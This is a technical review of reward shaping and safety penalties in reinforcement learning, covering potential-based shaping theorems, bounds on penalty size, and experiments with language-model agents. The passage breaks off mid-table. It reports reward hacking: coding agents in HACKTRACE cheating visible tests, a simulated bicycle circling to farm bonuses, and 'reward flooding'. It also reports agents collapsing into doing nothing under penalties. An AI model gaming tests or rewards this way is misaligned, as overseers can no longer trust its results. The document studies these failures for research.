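A test on software repair shows what happens when every attempt fails. An 8-billion-parameter model fixed essentially no bugs, so outcome rewards gave it nothing to learn from, and it stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per episode. With credits and penalties, two runs reached 6.5 and 11.4. Some of that increase was inevitable, because the credits rewarded running tests and making edits. Li and Shi regard the fall in penalised behaviour as better evidence. This is true of the fall in repeated failed commands, but a model rewarded for running tests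 will also make fewer untested edits. Neither run fixed any more bugs.

### When the safest move is to do nothing

In another experiment, Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with only a penalty for each proof step that produced an error. Its success rate fell to essentially zero on all three seeds. The highest possible return in this setup is zero, and a model that attempts nothing achieves it. The standing robots, by contrast, were stuck at a poor policy when a better one existed. When Li and Shi added a credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed and the third reached perfect success.

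Keeping the outcome reward doesn't fully prevent this. If every attempt in a group fails, the outcome reward contributes nothing to the update and the penalty is again the only signal. In an airline customer-service task, agents trained with an outcome reward and generic rules, such as confirming before acting, stopped making the risky calls within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this collapse, but one set of them still seems to have slowed learning. After 20 rounds, agents trained with that set averaged a reward of 0.35, compared with 0.50 for agents trained only on the outcome. Li and Shi report no spread for these two figures, but the agents in this task succeeded often enough for a slowdown to show.

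From these experiments they derive four design rules:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Give a credit for the compliant action as well as a penalty for the violation.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the compliant action, and that it can't earn the credit by faking compliance.

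The evidence for the last two is mixed. On held-out tasks with five seeds, agents trained with the full method reliably succeeded without violations, while agents trained with the outcome reward and the penalty but no credits or demonstrations did not. The comparison as described includes no agents that had demonstrations but no penalty, so it is unclear how much the full-method agents learned by imitation.

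An agent may need a demonstration to learn a behavior it never tries on its own. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, so it never earned credit for reading it, and every method based only on rewards stayed at zero success. A single demonstration raised success on new instances to 100%.

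Another safeguard that could help here comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that a model given an easy goal and a hard one tends to optimize the easy one, even when the hard one has more weight. They give the easy reward only when the model also meets a threshold on the hard goal. If a model were rewarded for obeying a rule only when it completed the task, it would gain nothing by giving up. But the reward would no longer distinguish between failed attempts, and distinguishing between them is one of the main reasons for using a penalty in group-relative training.

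### Credit for progress

The faster learning that Li and Shi report comes mainly from rewarding progress, not from penalties. In their theorem-proving experiments, a model earned a credit each time it reduced the number of statements left to prove. With these credits, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 rounds of training over five seeds, compared with 7.0 with the outcome reward alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 5.4 and 8.5 rounds. Three of the five outcome-only runs of the larger model broke down during training, but none of the runs with progress credits did.

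A credit for partial progress helps only if the model sometimes makes some. On one set of software bugs, passing some of the tests would have counted as partial progress, but none of 156 attempts passed any, so a credit could not have distinguished them. A penalty for bad commands can still distinguish such attempts, which is Li and Shi's main argument for using one.

The speed-up is modest, and single runs can be misleading. In one early run, learning was 2.4 times as fast with progress credits, but the advantage reversed in a repeat run with the same configuration.

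## When does shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Adding a reward for progress or a penalty for violations can change which policy is optimal, as well as how fast the agent learns. An optimal policy stays optimal in two cases. If the added reward is potential-based, its bonuses and penalties cancel out over time, so the optimal policy stays the same in any task. If the monitor only subtracts penalties, a policy that is optimal for the task and never breaks the rule stays optimal, however large the penalty. Rewarding the agent for obeying the rule can change the optimal policy, and a large reward can make it optimal never to finish the task.

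### A charge that the agent gets back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the main result. The designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. On every step, the training program adds this to the task reward:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Whatever function the designer chooses, the same policies are optimal with and without the addition.

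To see why, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted values of F:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to the potential of every state between the first and the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Klassen (2016), in a lecture also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that a policy that is near-optimal under the shaped reward is also near-optimal for the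 task. For example, an agent within 0.1 of the best shaped return is also within 0.1 of the best task return.

For the robot in the room, suppose the designer sets Φ = −c on the wet floor and 0 everywhere else.

| Step of the shortcut | Added reward F | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to the wet floor | −0.9c | −0.81c |
| Wet floor to the goal | +c | +0.81c |

The robot loses reward when it enters the wet floor and gains the same amount back when it leaves. The shortcut is still worth 8.1 and the detour 6.561, so the shortcut stays best for any c. An ordinary violation penalty never gives the lost reward back, so a penalty of 5 lowers the shortcut's value to 3.6, below the detour's.

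Potential-based shaping therefore can't serve one of the main purposes of a safety penalty, because if the best policy for the task is unsafe, it remains the best policy. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) avoids potential-based shaping for this reason. Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it couldn't observe, and penalised it on every step within 80 mm of a pillar, with no later bonus to cancel the penalty. Arms trained this way took paths about 19% longer than arms penalised only for collisions, but their closest distance to a pillar averaged 47.9 mm, compared with 9.6 mm.

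The wider margin helped when Hao replaced the pillars with thicker ones, 55 mm in radius instead of 30 mm. The arms trained with the proximity penalty reached the goal without a collision in 89.4% of episodes, compared with 9.5% for those trained without it. A potential-based version of the penalty would have subtracted reward as the arm approached a pillar and added it back as the arm moved away, so the optimal path would not have changed.

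### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. In the wording that *Robusta* (2021) reproduces, if F is not potential-based, then there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy under the shaped reward is optimal under the task reward. Every other kind of shaping therefore changes the optimum in at least one task, though it may be harmless in the task at hand.

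For example, the violation penalty in the room can't be potential-based, because it lowers the shortcut's return by 0.9c and doesn't change the detour's, whereas a potential would add the same amount to both. With c = 0.1 and a goal reward of 10, the shortcut is still optimal. If the goal reward were only 0.5, the same penalty would make the detour better, with a return of 0.328 against the shortcut's 0.315.

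The 1999 converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so it allows for environments where the robot jumps from one corner of the room to another. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) strengthened this result by proving that even if the designer knows which moves are impossible, potentials are still the only additions that are safe for every task reward. Their proof requires that whenever two different states could come next, different actions might lead to them. This condition holds in a typical gridworld where the designer doesn't know where the walls are.

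When the task is fully specified, some reward changes other than potential-based shaping also preserve the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that do so for a given task. In the room, these include every violation penalty below 1.71, but a designer can rarely compute such a limit for a realistic task.

Some researchers have tried to convert arbitrary rewards into a form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 method seemed to do this until a 2022 paper showed that it could change the optimal policy. The 2022 paper proposed shrinking the added reward to zero by the end of training. That is sensible when the reward is a hint about how to do the task, but a safety penalty reduced to zero would no longer discourage unsafe behavior.

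### Penalties for rules that the best policy already obeys

A violation penalty can also leave the optimum alone without being potential-based. Write J(π) for the expected task return of a policy π and P(π) for its expected total penalty, which is never negative. Suppose some policy π* is optimal for the task and never triggers the monitor, so that P(π*) = 0. Then for any other policy π,

J(π) − P(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ J(π*) = J(π*) − P(π*)

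The left side is the shaped return of π, and the right side is the shaped return of π*, so π* is still optimal. The penalty can only lower the returns of the other policies, so this holds for a penalty of any size.

The same line shows that another policy can equal π* under the shaped reward only if it does the task equally well and incurs no penalty. A policy that matches π* on task reward by breaking the rule is therefore no longer optimal under any penalty above zero. The coding agents in HACKTRACE faced something close to this situation, because a program that passed the visible tests earned 1 whether or not it cheated. If the model could have solved every problem honestly, and the monitor had scored honest programs at exactly zero, even a tiny penalty would have made honesty optimal. Weak penalties still failed to suppress the cheating, so even if the optimal policy follows the rule,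 training may not reach it.

Many common test environments appear to meet the condition, because a violation there kills the agent. In WiseML's grids, no good route goes through the water, so a penalty for stepping into it can't change the best route. But breaking the light rule by crossing the second room in the dark can save a few steps. If WiseML had only changed the reward, without blocking any actions, one penalty of 0.1 would have outweighed a saving of up to 20 steps, ignoring discounting, so it could have changed the optimal policy.

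The condition also depends on what the monitor reports. In the safety-layer study, the penalty applied throughout a strip beside each wall, so a fast route might be penalized without touching anything. On a slippery cliff, even a careful agent sometimes falls, so there may be no good policy with a violation rate of exactly zero. A larger penalty can then make it worth staying further from the edge. The best policy for docking a spacecraft probably breaks the speed limit, because the spacecraft can speed early and brake late. False alarms, covered in a later section, can make the condition fail even for a policy that obeys the rule.

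Ending an episode at a collision deters an agent from colliding only if continuing would earn more reward than stopping. Hao's arm receives a negative reward on every step until it reaches the goal. In preliminary runs, Hao ended the episode at the first collision, and arms without the proximity penalty ended up colliding in every training episode. Hao treats this as a failure to learn the task. A likely explanation is that an untrained arm loses less reward by crashing immediately than by wandering for 100 steps. In the main experiment, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step, so the best policy for the task no longer had to avoid them.

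When violations end the attempt and the condition holds, the tests are well suited to measuring learning speed, because the optimal policy is the same with and without the penalty. They can't show whether a penalty would replace an unsafe optimal policy with a safe one.

### Rewards for obeying

Instead of penalising violations, a designer could give the agent a bonus b for every step that complies with the rule. Unlike the penalty, this bonus also rewards the agent for taking longer. In the room, the robot receives the bonus on the first and third steps of the shortcut and on all five steps of the detour. If it stays on the dry floor forever, it receives a discounted total of b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b.

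| Plan | Shaped return | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8.1 + 1.81b | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Detour | 6.561 + 4.0951b | 8.6 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Never finish | 10b | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The bonus works as intended only between about 0.67 and 1.11. The robot does best by walking through the water if the bonus is smaller, and by never finishing if it is larger. The upper limit is the goal reward times (1 − γ)/γ, so with γ = 0.99 the limit drops to about 0.1.

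A bonus of b for each compliant step is the same as a penalty of b for each violation plus a constant reward of b for every step. If all episodes are the same length, the constant reward adds the same total to every policy and doesn't change which one is optimal. But it gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode if the agent can influence when the episode ends.

The best-known case of an agent collecting bonuses instead of finishing is a simulated bicycle. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. According to Bahrpeyma, this failure prompted the 1999 theorem. Klassen gives a simplified version in which each step has a reward of −1, each step forward adds a bonus of 3 and the goal is worth 100. Going one step forward and one step back earns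 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position forward, the step back earns −4 and the round trip earns −2, the same as without a bonus.

Language models that write reward functions make similar mistakes. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes, and list "reward flooding" as one of two common faults. To detect it, their software flags agents that earn a lot of shaped reward but rarely complete the task. In a small grid with lava, agents trained on a reward that a language model wrote in one attempt succeeded in 38.2% of episodes, compared with 64.4% for agents with no shaping. Results varied widely across the ten seeds, and other faults in the written rewards may have contributed to the lower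 success rate.

### The end of the episode

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy only if it is implemented correctly, and the most common mistake is giving the final state a nonzero potential. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) then stays in the return, and its size depends on when and where the agent finishes. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts the episode off.

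They also show that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential, which explains the problem with compliance bonuses. A bonus of b per step corresponds to a potential of −b/(1 − γ) in every state, including the goal. If the goal's potential were set to zero, the robot would receive 10b on its last step, exactly compensating for the bonuses it gives up by finishing, so it would no longer gain by delaying.

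Requiring terminal states to have zero potential makes safety monitors harder to use for shaping. If stepping into lava ends the episode, the lava must have a potential of zero, the same as the goal. The designer can't give the lava a lower potential to mark it as bad and can only adjust the potentials of the squares around it.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, appear to have missed this requirement. In their method, a language model scores the agent's progress on its current subgoal from 0 to 1, and the potential is a multiple of that score. They argue that even badly wrong scores can't change the optimal policy, and check this on a task with three states and a best return of 0.9. They report a shaped return of 0.71 when the potential is 1 everywhere. If the shaping had cancelled properly, the return would have been 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The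 extra 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state.

None of the four potentials tested changed the optimal policy. But in the same task, a constant potential of −2 would have changed it by making it better to move back and forth between the first two states forever. The language model never gives negative scores, so it wouldn't produce this potential, but the theorem is supposed to cover any bounded function.

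### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko showing that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the program uses the same potential for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived.

Suppose the designer raises c from 1 to 2 while the robot is standing on the wet floor. After discounting, the robot's penalty for entering was 0.81, but its bonus for leaving is 1.62, so the shaping has rewarded a violation in that run. The program can prevent this by using the old value of c until the robot has left.

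Algorithms that reuse stored experience, such as SAC, have a similar problem. If the program updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the potentials no longer cancel in the sum. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, recalculate the shaping rewards of all stored steps whenever their potential changes. By Bahrpeyma's analysis, this is valid shaping with a fixed potential between updates, but each update gives the agent a new reward function. The theorem doesn't cover how well the agent learns when its reward function keeps changing.

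The method of Hounwanou and colleagues has a second gap. When the agent completes a subgoal, their program scores its arrival against the old subgoal and its next departure against the new one. Suppose the agent opens a door, which scores 1 under the old subgoal but only 0.2 under the new one. The agent keeps the difference of 0.8, which is in effect a bonus for completing the subgoal. If the language model later brings back an old subgoal, the agent may be able to collect the bonus again, much as the agent in the bicycle example did. The three-state check couldn't have revealed this because it has no subgoals to switch between. Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal would fix the problem.

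### Using the monitor's state as a potential

That fix treats the current subgoal as part of the state, and the same idea works for a safety monitor. For the rule about turning on the light before entering, a designer could give the monitor's states Dark, Lit and Broken potentials of 0, 1 and −c. The robot then earns a reward as soon as it turns on the light. These potentials are a function of the robot's position and the monitor's state together, though not of position alone, so the theorem applies to the pair. Ng and colleagues used this approach in an experiment where an agent had to collect numbered flags in order and the potential depended on how many it had collected.

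Later shaping rewards cancel the penalty for a violation even if the monitor stays in Broken until the episode ends. Entering in the dark gives a shaping reward of −0.9c. Each further step in Broken gives +0.1c, and the last step of the episode gives +c. After discounting, these later rewards add up to exactly 0.9c. So this kind of shaping can guide the robot towards the light switch, but it can't make the switch worth visiting if the task reward doesn't.

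*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) allows the potential to depend on everything the agent has experienced. For agents that learn how to learn across many tasks, it proves that shaping rewards based on such potentials are the only added rewards guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm.

The agent still needs to see the monitor's state, as it does with an ordinary penalty. Suppose two routes lead to the doorway, and the robot turns on the light on only one of them. Suppose also that there is no discounting, and that Lit has a potential of 1 while all other states have a potential of 0. On the route with the light, the robot receives a shaping reward of 1 when the light comes on and −1 when the episode ends, so shaping adds nothing to the total reward.

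But many algorithms judge a step by the estimated value of the state it leads to, and a robot that observes only its position averages the two cases at the doorway. If the light was on in half of its earlier runs, it will estimate a later deduction of 0.5 after either route. The route with the light then seems to gain 0.5 and the other to lose 0.5, so the robot may choose the first even when the second is almost a point better. An algorithm that compares the returns of complete runs would avoid this mistake.

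### The same optimum, sooner or later

A guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy does not limit how long training takes to reach it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows why for algorithms that store an estimated return for each state and action. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates are higher by the potential Φ. With the usual ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. The potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is. The agent corrects a bad guess with enough experience, but this might take a very long time.

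For the robot in the room, the potential of −c amounts to an initial guess that the wet floor is bad. The first time the robot steps there, its estimate for that move falls, and it then tends to stay away until random exploration brings it back. This delays its discovery of the shortcut. It may also prevent some violations early in training, but only until the robot has learned the task.

Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. In a 25 by 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the best achievable return from each state as the potential, so that every correct move earns exactly 0 and every wrong move earns less. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were at or very near 0. When they were 1 or −1, it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. With initial estimates of 1, every untried move looks better than the correct one, so the agent has to try them all. With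 −1, a wrong move tried first can look better than the correct move the agent hasn't tried yet.

Their 2026 experiments show both the guarantee and the effect on speed. A small vision-language model compared pairs of camera images and judged which was closer to the goal, and the researchers turned these judgements into a potential for a simulated robot arm. Over five runs per task, the arm learned faster with this potential than with a reward for success alone. Using such judgements directly as an extra reward hurt learning in three of the five main tasks.

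They then replaced the model with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate. Even when every answer was wrong, the arms eventually learned the task, although at first they did worse than arms with no shaping. Shaping clearly sped up learning once accuracy reached about 60%.

Despite the theorem, learning can also fail in practice. *RECREG* (2026) tested two forms of potential-based shaping while training a backup policy for safety rules that unfold over time. One form made learning more stable. The other made it slightly unstable in one test, and in another test the agent learned the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

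Learning speed has to be explained by something other than the optimal policy. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, focus on the "reward horizon", roughly the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. According to Bahrpeyma's summary of their result, if the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical part of the task instead of the whole task. On this account, shaping helps when it brings informative rewards closer to the actions that earn them.

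Potential-based shaping would have no effect in some language-model training. Group-relative methods often give each attempt a single score, without discounting. If the final potential is zero, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to that score. All attempts in a group start from the same task, so this term is the same for each, and subtracting the group average removes it. A potential could help such a model only if the algorithm also assigned credit to individual steps.

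## How large must a penalty be to make the optimal policy safe?

An ordinary violation penalty can change the optimal policy from an unsafe one to a safe one, which potential-based shaping can't do. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, if a safe policy exists, some finite penalty makes the best safe policy optimal, and every larger penalty does too. Three published formulas each give a penalty that is certain to be large enough, but the penalties they give for the same task can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. If the environment is random and every way of doing the task carries some risk, a large enough penalty makes it optimal to do nothing, so the designer can't just pick a huge number.

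### A bound from the number of states

The formula that requires the least knowledge comes from Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent decides at each step whether a vehicle runs under an untrusted controller or a safe backup. In one version of the task, it earns 1 point for every step with the untrusted controller. The agent is therefore learning the switching rule of a safety monitor. In every unsafe state, the training program replaces the task reward with

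−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

where n is the number of states and r_max is the largest task reward available on one step. The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and that no task reward is negative.

A safe policy never receives the penalty, so its return is at least 0. An unsafe policy might collect r_max on every other step, which is worth at most r_max/(1 − γ) in total. But it can't put off the violation for long. Some optimal policy always chooses its action from the current state alone, and in a deterministic system such a policy repeats itself forever once it returns to a state it has already visited. If it ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so at some step k smaller than n. Its return is then at most

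r_max/(1 − γ) − γᵏ · r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)) = r_max/(1 − γ) · (1 − γᵏ⁻ⁿ)

Since k is smaller than n, γᵏ⁻ⁿ is greater than 1 and the return is negative. An unsafe policy of this kind therefore always does worse than a safe one. Safe policies keep their full task return, so the best of them is optimal under the shaped reward. If the optimal shaped return is negative, then no safe policy exists.

With r_max = 1, γ = 0.995 and n = 400 states, the formula sets the reward in unsafe states to about −1,485. The penalty is this large because it has to cover an agent that collects the maximum reward until the last possible moment and then breaks the rule, when discounting has shrunk the penalty most. Each extra state multiplies this bound on the penalty by 1/γ, so at γ = 0.995 the bound doubles every 138 states and exceeds 10²⁴ with 10,000 states. The bound is also larger for a more short-sighted agent.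 With 400 states and γ = 0.9, it is about 2 × 10¹⁹.

The bound can be much larger than necessary. If the room with the wet floor has 40 positions, the formula gives a penalty of about 6,800, but any penalty above 1.71 is enough.

Miller and colleagues avoided extremely large numbers by replacing n with the maximum length of an episode, which was 400 steps in most of their scenarios. The same argument works because any violation within the episode happens before that limit. But the guarantee then covers only the episode, so an agent could finish it already heading for an unavoidable crash.

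Their trained agents stayed safe in every test scenario, including some with starting conditions not seen in training. The agents often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than did two methods that decide by looking ahead. But in two of the five types of scenario, one of those methods used it more than the agents did, so training had found a safe policy but not the best one. The team tested the agent after each of 20 rounds of training and kept the best safe version.

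### A bound from the time left before a violation

A driver going too fast to stop before reaching a pedestrian can no longer avoid a collision, even though it hasn't happened yet. The penalty bound in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) is based on how long such a situation can last. An action is unsafe if it leaves the agent with no way to avoid a violation, and H is the largest number of steps from that action to the violation. For a car, H depends on how long it takes to brake to a stop.

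In their set-up, a violation ends the task, and the agent then loses C on every step forever. After an unsafe action, the best it can do is collect r_max for H steps before the losses begin:

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest task reward. The safe action is always better if the first expression is smaller than the second. Solving for C gives

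C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The number of states doesn't appear, because the comparison starts when the agent gives up its last chance of staying safe. It doesn't matter how long the agent behaved well before that.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.995 and H = 10, C only needs to exceed 0.051. Losing that amount on every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.3, roughly what the agent could earn in the ten steps before the violation.

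The proof assumes that the agent knows the effects of its actions. Thomas and colleagues extend it to an agent that learns a model of its environment, provided the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent must then judge each action by the worst state in the set. In practice, they averaged over the predictions instead, because planning for the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore well. On simulated robots, larger values of C led to substantially fewer violations during training but slower gains in reward.

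### The threshold theorem

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result. Suppose that the system is deterministic, that failure ends the task, and that once failure is unavoidable it happens within T steps. Then there is a finite threshold p\* such that for every single penalty above p\*, all optimal policies are safe wherever safety is possible, and all of them are the best safe policies. Their formula for the threshold uses four quantities besides γ and T:

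- U, the highest reward available on one step once failure is unavoidable
- a, the highest reward on an unsafe step
- b, the lowest reward on a safe step
- v, the return of the best safe policy from the least favourable state in which safety is still possible

An agent that can't avoid failure collects at most U on each step and pays the penalty p after at most T steps, so its return is at most U(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀp. An unsafe step earns at most a before that, while a safe step earns at least b, followed by a return of at least v. The optimal policy is therefore safe if

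a + γ[U(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀp] < b + γv

and solving for p gives

p\* = [U(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (a − b)/γ − v] / γᵀ

The threshold grows exponentially with T, as an example from the paper illustrates. A robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 point per unit of time while it falls, then breaks. Suppose crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and rewards at time t are multiplied by e⁻ᵗ. For a robot at the near edge, staying on the shelf is better when the penalty exceeds the following values.

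| Length of the fall | Penalty on hitting the ground | Penalty on leaving the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 39 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 295 | 2.0 |

The middle column follows the paper's formula. The last column applies the same comparison to a penalty that the robot receives as soon as it drives off. The safe choice is the same in both cases, but the later penalty must be larger to offset discounting during the fall. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one unsafe state leads to another, it is better to penalise the first. A monitor that detects unavoidable failures early therefore allows a much smaller penalty.

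The necessary penalty also depends on the task reward. In one simulation with γ = 0.6, a satellite failed if it crashed or drifted out of radio range. When the only reward was for being at the target point, any penalty above zero was enough, because the satellite could reach the target from every state where it could stay safe. When the reward was for being near the target distance at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111, because the satellite could collect this reward on its way to failure. A third version subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, which lowered the reward in some safe states and raised the necessary penalty to about 136.

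### What the designer has to know

Here is how the three formulas compare when rewards range from 0 to 1, γ is 0.995, there are 400 states and a violation occurs at most 10 steps after an unsafe action.

| Source | What the designer must know | What happens after a violation | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Number of states, largest reward | The agent can continue and earn more | 1,485 |
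| Thomas and colleagues | Longest time from unsafe action to violation, range of rewards | The agent loses C on every step | 0.051 per step, or 10.3 in total |
| Massiani and colleagues | Longest time to failure, rewards in safe and unsafe states, worst safe return | The task ends | 11.3 |

Much of the difference comes from knowing how soon a violation must follow. Replacing 400 with 10 in the first formula reduces the result from 1,485 to 210. The rest of the difference arises because the first formula allows for up to 200 points of further reward after a violation, while the other two allow for none.

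A designer can often estimate braking time but rarely the worst safe return, because that return depends on the best safe policy, which training is supposed to find. Massiani and colleagues accept that the minimum penalty often can't be computed, and they present their formula mainly as a guide to what raises or lowers that minimum. They also leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network only approximates the returns.

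### When every route carries some risk

So far, the robot could cross the room without risk of getting wet. Now suppose that on the first step of the detour, there is a 1% chance that it slips onto the wet floor and receives the penalty once, then continues as planned. The detour is then worth 6.561 − 0.01c on average, while the shortcut is still worth 8.1 − 0.9c and standing still is worth 0.

| Penalty c | Shortcut | Detour | Standing still | Optimal policy |
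|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 6.55 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 100 | −81.9 | 5.56 | 0 | Detour |
| 1,000 | −891.9 | −3.44 | 0 | Standing still |

The shortcut is best for penalties below about 1.73, the detour for penalties between about 1.73 and about 656, and standing still for larger penalties. The upper limit is the detour's task return divided by its risk, so a risk of 10% would lower it to about 66.

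With a safety penalty of 1,000, standing still is the best policy under the shaped reward, so better training would only make the robot learn it more reliably. The legged robots, by contrast, stood still because training failed. Adding a time penalty of 0.1 per step doesn't help much. It raises the upper limit on the safety penalty only to about 715, because discounting keeps the total time penalty for waiting forever at 1.

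A designer who assumed the room was deterministic and used the formula based on the number of states would choose a penalty of about 6,800, and the robot would never move. Miller and colleagues give a version for random systems, which divides the bound by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. That probability can be as low as bⁿ, where b is the smallest probability of any single transition. With b = 0.01 and n = 40, the penalty rises to about 7 × 10⁸³. The result is still correct, but under its definition, a safe policy has no chance of a violation, which in this room means standing still.

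Thomas and colleagues sketch a version that tolerates some risk. It counts an action as safe if the lowest achievable probability of a later violation is below some level p, and it assumes that every other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their inequalities have a solution only if qγᴴ is greater than p, so there must be a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions. They also remark that q can't exceed p, which would rule out any solution. This holds if some action's risk is exactly p, but not if there is a gap. The gap is wide in the room, where the risk is 1% on the detour and 100% on the step from A to the wet floor.

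Another approach is to define the safest policy as the one with the lowest chance of a violation, even if that chance isn't zero. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, do this for tasks without discounting in which unsafe states end the episode. They consider only policies that are certain to finish, which excludes standing still. The agent then receives this reward on reaching an unsafe state, or the lowest task reward if that is lower:

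(R_min − R_max) · D/K

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest task rewards per step. D is the largest average number of steps that any of these policies takes to finish. K (the paper's "controllability") is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. One policy can earn at most (R_max − R_min) · D more task reward than another. If the safer policy's chance of avoiding a violation is only 1 percentage point higher, the penalty has to be 100 times that advantage. With step rewards between −1 and 0, D = 50 and K = 0.01, the penalty has to be 5,000.

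Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that with any smaller penalty, the optimal policy is unsafe in every task. That can't be right in general, because a task whose best policy already avoids the unsafe states needs no penalty. D and K are hard to measure, so their agent estimates the penalty during training, as the next section describes. On a grid with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's chosen ones, small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones to slower convergence.

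A penalty cannot remove risk that remains whatever the agent does. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which is about training language models to reason under a constraint, describes what happens as the penalty grows without limit. If some policy can meet the constraint, the risk falls to zero. If none can, every policy's return falls without limit, so the penalty no longer gives a useful comparison between policies.

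### What a penalty can and can't express

Choosing a penalty means deciding how much task reward it takes to offset a violation. With a penalty of 100, the detour is better than standing still if the robot slips on fewer than about one trip in 15. With a penalty of 1,000, the detour is better only if the robot slips on fewer than one trip in 152. Standing still is over-cautious only if a wet robot is less bad for the designer than the penalty implies.

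*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this test to published rewards for self-driving cars by calculating how far a car must drive between collisions before driving earns more than staying parked. Even under the most cautious reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 would earn more by driving. By that standard, all of these penalties were much too small. But with a realistic penalty, a car that still crashes often while learning would earn most by staying parked. The paper therefore suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

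A designer also can't specify an acceptable level of risk with a single penalty. Suppose the designer accepts the robot getting wet on up to 10% of trips. The best policy within that limit takes the shortcut on about 9% of trips and the detour on the rest. But the optimal policy always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 1.73, and always takes the detour if it is above 1.73. At exactly 1.73, all mixtures are equally good, including one that always takes the shortcut. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone don't suit problems where some risk is acceptable. They expect penalties to harm performance in systems where no policy is certain to avoid failure.

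### Penalties that create a safety margin

A penalty for collisions alone gives an agent no reason to keep its distance from obstacles. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on autonomous driving, notes that such penalties treat a near miss the same as safer driving. If every step is also penalized, the best path passes as close to the obstacle as it can without a collision.

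Hao deliberately changed the optimal policy to avoid this, using the previous section's penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar. Hao also trained arms without this proximity penalty, raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10 to see whether that would have the same effect.

| Collision penalty per step | Proximity penalty | Average closest distance | Runs with at least 50% safe success on the thickest pillars |
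|---|---|---|---|
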